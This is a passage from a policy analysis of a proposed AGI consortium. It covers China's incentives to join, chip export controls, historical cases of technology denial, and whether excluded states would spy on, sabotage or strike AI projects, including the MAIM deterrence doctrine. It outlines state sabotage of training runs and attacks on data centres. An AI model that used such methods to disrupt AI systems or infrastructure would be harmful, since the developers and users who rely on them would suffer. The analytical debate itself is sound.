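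China stayed in both institutions while it waited. In 2013 Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, Germany and France joined despite American objections, and the bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in planned capital. The IMF reform took effect the same month.

Major decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank need 75% of the votes, and China began with about 26%, so it had given itself the kind of veto that the United States holds in the IMF and that MacAskill's design would deny China. The bank often finances projects with the World Bank, so China did not use it to replace the older institutions. China followed a similar path in 2025, when it launched an international mediation organisation in Hong Kong with 33 founding signatories, as Brookings reported.

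China has accepted minor roles for years when membership was useful, as in Galileo and the IMF, but neither stopped it from building an alternative. The consortium would, because a member would need permission to train a comparable model. If China joined and then built a rival model, as it built BeiDou to rival Galileo, it would have to do so in secret and break the treaty.

### Why China might join

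China's strongest reason to accept junior membership would be a wide and growing lead by the consortium. If the lead grew as it does in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, China might think it had little chance of catching up. As a member, it could buy the chips that export controls now block and use them for anything the treaty allowed, such as running models in factories and hospitals. These uses could bring China large economic gains even if it never trained a frontier model.

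Chinese leaders may also fear losing control of AI. In September 2026, after American executives had called for slower development, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the faster AI advanced, the sooner governments had to improve their defences against loss of control. *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026) reports that he also said individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone. The day before he spoke, Chinese authorities had published the third version of their AI safety framework. If Beijing believed that a race could end in disaster, it would have a reason to accept limits even from a body it disliked.

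Membership would also give China a seat on the board, where it could follow the project's budgets and plans. It might value this information more than its votes.

China has signed joint texts despite its rivalry with Washington. In September it joined the United States and other G20 governments in a consensus statement on emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). But the statement covered easy subjects such as standards and workforce training, and China took part as a full member of the G20.

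### Why China might refuse

China has the world's second-largest AI industry and has just founded its own AI organisation. As a junior member, it would pay up to $230 billion and rank below countries that have never trained a frontier model. Chinese leaders have also told other governments for years that no small group should set the rules, so applying to join such a group would embarrass them.

China would also have to trust the founders. A two-thirds vote would decide whether China was in good standing, and the nine founders would have enough votes to decide this alone. The promise to respect China's sovereignty would depend on the states that China most suspects of wanting to violate it. In June 2026 the United States cut off even its closest allies from two American models without warning, so China could hardly count on better treatment.

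Inspection would add to the distrust. To check that a Chinese model could not automate AI research, overseers would have to examine the model and perhaps its developer's plans, and Beijing might suspect them of spying. China has been wary of much weaker checks, such as the Pax Silica customs project in Panama, which would only verify cargo. In September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the project, citing media claims that it served a technological blockade of China. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that Guo, answering for the ministry, criticised exclusive groupings.

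The consortium would have grown out of efforts to deny China chips. Chinese officials might see a member's right to buy them as temporary, and would want to keep building their own chip industry in case the founders changed their minds. The founders would probably take that as evidence that China was preparing to leave.

Some of the benefits would also be worth less to China than to other countries. Chinese rules require generative AI services for the public to reflect "core socialist values". The project's models would follow principles the founders approved, so the Communist Party might not let ordinary citizens use them. China could still use them in science and industry, but it would rely on foreign systems it could not alter.

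China would probably refuse junior membership while American companies are perhaps 6–12 months ahead, because it could still hope to catch up and membership would require it to stop trying. Good standing without membership would be easier to accept because China would not have to pay or publicly take a lower rank, but China would face the same training limit without gaining access to chips. A longer American lead would make membership more attractive but also make China more afraid of what the founders could do with their AI. China would then have to decide whether it would be safer to join the consortium or try to stop it.

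### Terms that might change the answer

The founders could improve the offer in several ways:

- They could give China a veto over changes to the promises on sovereignty, chips and profits, but not over training or deployment. Raising the threshold for all major decisions from two-thirds to 80% would also give a 23% shareholder a veto, but over far more than Washington would be likely to accept.
- China could hold a part of the key that protects the model weights, under rules that let the founders decrypt a model without it. This would give China more status than power.
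- Chinese inspectors could check the project's data centres under the same rules that foreign inspectors followed in China. Staff from neutral countries could do the most sensitive work on both sides.
- The members could deliver chips in stages as China accepted each limit, so that it did not have to give up its own frontier training in return for a promise.
- Washington could let members of the consortium also belong to China's organisation. This would cost it little, but it would have to drop the position in its draft letter.
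- The treaty could set an early date for revising the shares. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China would probably want the revision before AGI, since afterwards the founders might no longer need its agreement.

China would probably ask for the veto first, since it secured one in its own development bank. That would be the hardest demand for the founders to grant, because a Chinese veto over the treaty's central promises would be difficult to take back if China broke the training limit. Reciprocal inspection and dual membership would be easier to grant, and Washington could offer both before the two sides agreed on voting rights.

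## Does denying technology make excluded states race harder?

The founders would offer China membership later but deny it technology now, withholding chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and models, mainly through export controls. Denial reduces what a country can do today, but it may also lead the country to spend more on becoming independent of its suppliers.

Both effects can occur at once, so the result depends on when one measures it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's supply of AI compute would grow by 20% a year if it could buy freely. Denial halves the supply at once, but raises growth to 35% because China puts more money into its own chips. The supply under denial catches up after *t* years, when

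0.5 × 1.35ᵗ = 1.2ᵗ, so *t* = log 2 / log(1.35/1.2) ≈ 5.9 years.

If denial raised growth only to 25%, catching up would take 17 years. In both cases, a government would consider denial a success if it expected AGI within five years and a failure if it expected AGI in twenty.

### Chinese spending and output since 2022

China has spent much more on chips since the United States introduced its broad controls in October 2022.

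| Indicator | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the national chip fund | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
| Sales of chipmaking equipment in China | $29.6 billion (2021) | $36.6 billion (2023), $49.6 billion (2024) |
| Revenue of Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker | 9.7 billion yuan (2021) | 22.1 billion yuan (2023), 29.8 billion (2024) |

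The controls do not explain all of this. The first two funds each equalled about 0.2% of China's annual economic output and the third about 0.25%, so the increase is smaller relative to the economy than in cash terms. Naura's revenue grew by 60% in 2021, faster than in any of the next three years. Much of the extra spending on equipment went to foreign companies, because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines before new restrictions took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

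Huawei is a clearer example of a company that responded to denial by trying harder. In May 2019 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Between 2018 and 2022 Huawei's revenue fell by 11%, but its research spending rose by 59%. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it had to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips.

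All this effort has produced few AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US export control agency, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei would release the training version of its next AI chip three quarters early, but had admitted that supply could not keep up. Memory is another obstacle. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own, but has not named its supplier.

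China has done much better with older types of chip. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half the world's total. Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers partly because the allies might extend their controls. But this expansion began eight years before the 2022 controls, which were aimed mainly at advanced chips.

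Chinese companies also kept using American chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Other companies legally rented chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping this rental trade in August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it.

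Chinese developers also learned to do more with weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the first American rules. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections between the chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how Tencent powered its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia H20s, which the controls also allowed at the time. They argue that these efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States.

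Export controls on chips may have made DeepSeek more inventive and still left it with worse models than it would otherwise have built. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. American developers also want to save compute, and they can apply the methods that Chinese companies publish to far more chips.

### Comparing controlled firms with others

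Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, tried to isolate the effect of U.S. controls on companies traded on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. They measured how each company changed after Washington put it on the Entity List, and subtracted the change over the same period at similar companies that were not on the list. By this measure, being put on the list significantly increased both patent applications and research spending.

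Other researchers made the same kind of comparison with an international patent database and found the opposite. After listing, firms filed fewer patents, and the quality of those patents fell.

Both results are hard to interpret. Chinese authorities have paid firms to file patents, so the number of applications is a poor measure of technical progress. The US government tends to list firms in strategic industries, which might have grown faster than others anyway. Unlisted firms may also fear being listed next and start replacing American suppliers, which would make the effect of listing look smaller than it is.

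*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields of technology instead of firms. In fields that the US had restricted, American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% relative to other fields, but Chinese applications in China did not fall significantly. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9–40% relative to those at the European and world patent offices. The study suggests that some Chinese firms had less reason to innovate once their American market shrank, so restrictions may discourage research among exporters.

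An earlier round of controls provides a cleaner test because it left researchers a natural comparison group. In 2007 the United States tightened controls on exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials first considered 77 groups of products but spared 18. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 which found that they led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. The result may not apply to AI chips, because SMIC cannot replace an EUV machine with a few years of work, as manufacturers often can with other imported components.

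### What China could buy in late 2026

Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip that the United States allows China to buy. Washington barred it until 2025, when President Trump agreed to sales to approved customers. Officials have reviewed applications individually since January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and Washington collects a 25% tariff on them.

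Beijing then blocked most of the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models.

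If the figure of 600,000 chips is right, Beijing was keeping out more than twice as much computing power as the Oxford blueprint attributed to the whole country in October 2025. But the figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, whereas Nvidia reported selling China only $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October.

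On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

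But Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price. The shortage of H200 orders therefore has more to do with Beijing's restrictions than with weak demand.

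The US rule of 19 November restricts rented computing. BIS (2026), the export control agency, said its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, applies anywhere in the world if the exporter knows of that use.
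- Data centres that already provided this much must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exemption.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to serve customers or run small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model at one site. The threshold also covers linked data centres that work as one.

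Moonshot expects its major releases to take at least twice as long without overseas computing, and the rule could slow other developers too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that Z.AI, another Chinese company, may have to postpone its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. But that model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

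The rules could soon change again. Trump and Xi did not resolve their disputes over chips when they met on 19 November, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Would China have sought self-reliance anyway?

Supporters of the controls say that China had already decided to replace foreign chips. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers while other countries depended on it. China would therefore buy American technology only until it could make its own. The dates partly support this. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within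 ten years.

Chhabra also argued that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that production was probably about 100 times as large. Together these figures suggest a gap of up to 400 to 1. Five months later the paper by Anthropic, where Chhabra heads national security work, put Nvidia's output at only 25 times Huawei's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tight controls.

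Critics reply that the controls, not a government plan, persuaded Chinese companies to buy inferior chips. In 2018 Huawei still bought about $11 billion in goods from American suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He too had a commercial interest. Analysts now expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

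Critics also worry about American research budgets. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied US suppliers that export controls barred from selling to selected Chinese firms. According to CEPA, it found that the controls cost the suppliers $130 billion in market value and reduced their profits and employment. But a CSIS study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation. Since then, Nvidia has gained plenty of other customers among AI companies elsewhere.

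The H200 episode is the best evidence so far, because Washington relaxed a control and Beijing kept the chips out. Lifting more controls now would probably not end China's push for self-reliance, but the controls may still have helped cause it. After China lost access in 2022, its officials had good reason to expect that Washington might withdraw a new licence too, as the November rule did for rented chips.

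Better data could narrow the disagreement:

- **Procurement records** from before 2018 would show whether Chinese companies were already replacing foreign chips that nobody had threatened to withhold.
- **Sales of chipmaking tools by type** would show whether domestic firms gained market share faster where foreign governments had imposed controls than where they had not.
- **Counts of working AI chips** from SMIC's factories would show whether higher spending has led to higher output. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes these figures.
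- **Release dates in 2027** would help to measure the effect of the November rule, if researchers compared developers that had rented chips abroad with those that had not. They would also have to allow for the crackdown on distillation.

These comparisons could show how much extra Chinese effort the controls caused and how much capability they prevented, but not whether the time gained was worth that effort, because that depends on when AGI arrives.

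### China's atomic bomb

People who argue that denial backfires often cite China's nuclear programme. Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955, after the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help and promised a sample bomb and technical data. It withdrew that promise in June 1959, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled about 1,400 experts from all parts of the Chinese economy.

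China's leaders responded to the Soviet refusal by trying harder to build a bomb. They code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. In 1961, during a famine, they debated whether the country could afford it and decided to continue. The following year Premier Zhou Enlai took charge of a commission that could direct ministries and factories to support the work. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

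China's nuclear weapons programme was already four years old when the Soviet Union withdrew its help. The withdrawal strengthened China's determination, but it probably also delayed the bomb, since China never received the promised sample or much of the help with its design.

China's two routes to bomb material show how much the earlier Soviet help mattered. Soviet engineers had delivered most of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou before they left, and it produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. They left little more than foundations at the Jiuquan plutonium reactor, which did not start until 1966, so China's first bomb used uranium.

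Chinese chipmakers are in some ways like the Lanzhou engineers, because they already have foreign machines and staff who know how to use them. But the Lanzhou engineers, like the builders of Britain's bomb, had a fixed goal, while the chipmakers are trying to match a technology that keeps improving. A chip as good as Nvidia's best of 2022 would be years behind in 2026.

### Denied programmes that stalled

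China's nuclear weapons programme is famous because it succeeded. Programmes that were denied technology and failed are much less well known, so anyone who studies only cases like China's will conclude that denial does not work.

Libya asked China for a nuclear weapon in about 1970, and China refused. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, but Libya could not get the larger facilities it wanted. From the 1990s it secretly bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 American and British officials intercepted a shipment of parts, and in December Libya gave up the programme. After more than thirty years it had no bomb and had never run a working enrichment plant. Libya had kept trying, but it lacked the engineers and industry to make what others would not sell.

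Soviet computing is a closer parallel to AI chips. The United States and its allies restricted exports through COCOM. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers, and its spies obtained Western designs and equipment. It had excellent mathematicians and spent heavily, but was still years behind in the 1980s. The controls were one reason. Another was that Soviet factories had little incentive to improve their products, and a third was that copying IBM committed the country to following an American company.

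China today has far more industrial strength than Libya had, and more competition between companies than the Soviet Union allowed. Both advantages make China more likely to succeed, but they also introduce a second bias. Governments try hardest to deny technology to the rivals most capable of building it, so some of those rivals would have succeeded anyway. A fair test would include every state that faced denial and compare those with similar industries.

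Pressure from an ally can also end such a programme. In 1976, the United States pressed South Korea into cancelling its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea depended on American troops, so Washington could combine denial with a threat to withdraw protection. A consortium could not make the same threat to China, which does not rely on its members for protection.

### What would a declared AGI consortium add?

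China already has a strong motive to make its own chips. If a consortium announced that it was building AGI, China would also fear falling behind permanently. Its leaders might see today's controls as a serious obstacle to industry and the armed forces, but a plan for an AGI monopoly as a threat to their rule. China could afford to respond. A chip fund worth 1% of its 2024 GDP would be about 1.35 trillion yuan, four times the size of its latest one.

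China would not quickly get EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory by spending more, so in the first few years the extra spending might mostly raise wages and prices in its chip industry. Such spending would achieve more the longer AGI took to arrive.

Each ally that joined the consortium would make denial more effective at first, but would also give Chinese chipmakers more customers later. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) modelled a complete end to US chip sales to China. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain about $62 billion of that, and Chinese firms only $9 billion. If the allied firms also stopped selling those chips to China, Chinese buyers would have to use domestic ones or go without. The sums would be smaller under a consortium, because it would restrict only some types of chip.

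The consortium could offset this by offering chips to members, though Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would discount the offer heavily.

The fastest way for China to race harder would be to pool the chips it already has. The Oxford blueprint counted the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in China, spread across several companies and many data centres that use much of this compute to serve customers. If the government could gather it all for a single training run, it could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, in about four months. Pooling the chips would be technically difficult and would disrupt Chinese businesses, so Beijing has little reason to do it during ordinary commercial competition. A declared race for AGI could change that, and stricter export controls could not stop China from using chips already in the country.

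## Would an excluded power sabotage or strike the project?

An excluded power that neither wanted to join the consortium nor expected to win the race could try to stop the project. Nearly any such attack would be preventive, meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger. A preemptive strike, by contrast, forestalls an attack that seems imminent. Historians often call Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 preemptive, because Egyptian troops had massed near the border. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because the reactor was not yet running.

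Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not. A government that attacked an AI project would therefore want to claim self-defence. It could cite *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, though they concede that few people see it that way yet.

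### From spying to missiles

Espionage is the mildest option and the most likely. Spies could find out how close the project was to AGI, or steal its model weights. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to make better use of it, in which case it would not want to disrupt the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch American projects closely and that US security probably will not be good enough to stop it.

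In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers would spoil a training run so that the model performed worse than its developers expected. Training is unpredictable, so the developers might blame their own methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three nuclear precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never came close to a bomb, but sabotage was only one of several reasons. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Sabotage can also expose the spies who make it possible, so a government that was learning a lot from them might leave the project alone.

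A large, open cyberattack on data centres or their power supply would do more damage, and the members would look for someone to punish. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but it has not said how severe the attack would have to be.

China could also pressure Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. It could hold military exercises that disrupted shipping, insist on inspecting cargo, or impose a blockade, which would be an act of war. Export controls have probably reduced what China would lose by doing this, because its companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips. But a blockade, like an allied embargo on chips, would do little to stop a project that was a few months from AGI. China would have to act years earlier, when it was less sure that it needed to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,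 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The most severe option is a missile or drone strike on the data centres themselves. Against the United States, that would risk nuclear war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

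The argument for expecting sabotage or a strike is that rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the superintelligence might end nuclear deterrence by finding a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers or by building a reliable missile defence. If the owner lost control of it, every other country would be in danger too. Rivals also cannot rely on a promise that the owner will use its AI peacefully.

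Rivals also have the means to sabotage or strike the project. Frontier AI needs huge data centres that missiles can reach, and most AI companies have poor security. A government could bury its data centres, but spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would also take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

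A state that sought dominance would therefore have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. If every government understood this, none would try, and superintelligence would be postponed until they could agree on something better. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists, and that missiles would probably be unnecessary because cheaper, less visible sabotage would be enough.

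A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat therefore works even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they would disrupt and how far they would go. They would build large data centres away from cities, let rivals inspect them, and agree not to fortify them. Eventually, rivals might share off-switches for the most dangerous projects.

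### Objections to MAIM

Critics have raised four main objections.

**Unclear red lines.** Governments might not know which developments would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line, because it could quickly lead to superintelligence. But AI companies are automating research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun. Abecassis objects that the last stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that a vague threat can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they haven't said exactly how bad the attack would have to be.

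AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspection, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually hard to inspect. Its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, so inspectors would have to see code and data that also reveal commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the checking and report only whether a site was following the rules. This would require an AI inspector that both sides trust, and nobody has built one yet.

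*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that each side has hundreds of AI-related targets, and argues that neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even if an attack could stop the project, the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses it anyway. For example, if a project cost $1 trillion and its leaders valued success at $20 trillion, they would expect to gain by trying unless they thought the chance of losing it to sabotage was above 95%.

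Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research. The rival would also reveal its intentions by fortifying its data centres and refusing inspection. Inferring intentions from these actions is risky, because a frightened government would do the same things.

*Promoting Stability* calls MAIM "profoundly destabilizing" because both sides would be threatening to start a war under ambiguous conditions. Better defences would increase the danger because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, missiles would be the only threat left if projects could resist hacking and other sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these risks come from the race for superintelligence itself and would be worse without agreed rules. They are probably right that a race would tempt governments to use sabotage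 even without a doctrine for it. But a government that had publicly promised to attack might feel obliged to do so on weak evidence.

MAIM requires each side to stay vulnerable, which conflicts with the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. A consortium could not fully follow both, because protecting its data centres would weaken its rivals' ability to stop the project.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

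Governments have faced similar choices over rivals' nuclear weapons.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme, including by air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study later argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that an attack might miss important plants and would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the following month.

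American intelligence had made serious mistakes about China's nuclear programme. In August 1964 analysts thought China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. They expected a plutonium bomb and did not know that the Lanzhou plant was already producing weapons-grade uranium, although satellites had photographed both the plant and the test site. Judging a rival's AI would be harder, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

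The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, after their troops fought on the border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The United States signalled its disapproval. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September and agreed to hold border talks, but China was still worried enough to move its leaders out of Beijing in October. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack. Its threats probably helped bring China to the talks, but China kept building nuclear weapons and improved its relations with the United States.

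On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret programme. That programme enriched uranium at sites that foreign governments largely failed to notice. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, as supporters of the strike point out, and inspectors found and dismantled the programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

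Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor made Iraq's nuclear work harder to detect, though nobody can know whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner without it. A strike on an AI project could similarly drive developers to smaller, hidden sites.

Israel attacked a country without nuclear weapons, while Moscow held back from attacking one that had only a few. This suggests that China would be very reluctant to bomb data centres in the United States. But Washington could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the United States had thousands of its own. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence would make their arsenal useless, they could not count on it to protect them in the same way.

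### Data centres in the Iran war

Before 2026, governments attacked data centres mainly through computer networks, although Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran and the United States had physically attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by early August in the 2026 war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre.

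Iran hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain at least twice. After the 21 July attack, Iran said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that a data centre could both hold military data and serve ordinary customers, which makes it easy to call one a military target.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September Amazon said it still could not recover the data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas dates the first strikes to March, while Goldman dates the first one on Bahrain to 30 April. Despite the damage, customers with copies of their data elsewhere could usually switch to another site, and Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure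 for the year. Iran could destroy buildings cheaply with drones without slowing American AI much.

Iran was already at war when it attacked data centres, and it was trying to hurt its enemies' economies and armed forces. The attacks show how vulnerable data centres are, but not that a government would start a war to stop AI development. They do make a strike for that purpose easier to imagine, because governments can no longer assume that data centres are off limits.

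### Would leaders go to war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. According to a later version, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk depends on how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect whoever gets it first to keep them.

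In RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants were Americans in an exercise, so they may be a poor guide to Chinese leaders in a real crisis. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack.

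Chinese leaders might be calm about the consortium for years, then have a few months to decide whether to attack it if they saw the consortium's AI begin to improve itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues compare this situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles.

Russia may be more dangerous than its weak AI industry suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. It has a large nuclear arsenal and few important data centres to lose if the consortium's members retaliated in kind.

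Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. By that reasoning, the consortium might be the attacker. If it had AGI and China was about to build its own, some members might want to strike while they still had the advantage. Chinese leaders who expected this would have another reason to hide their work or act first.

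### What a consortium changes

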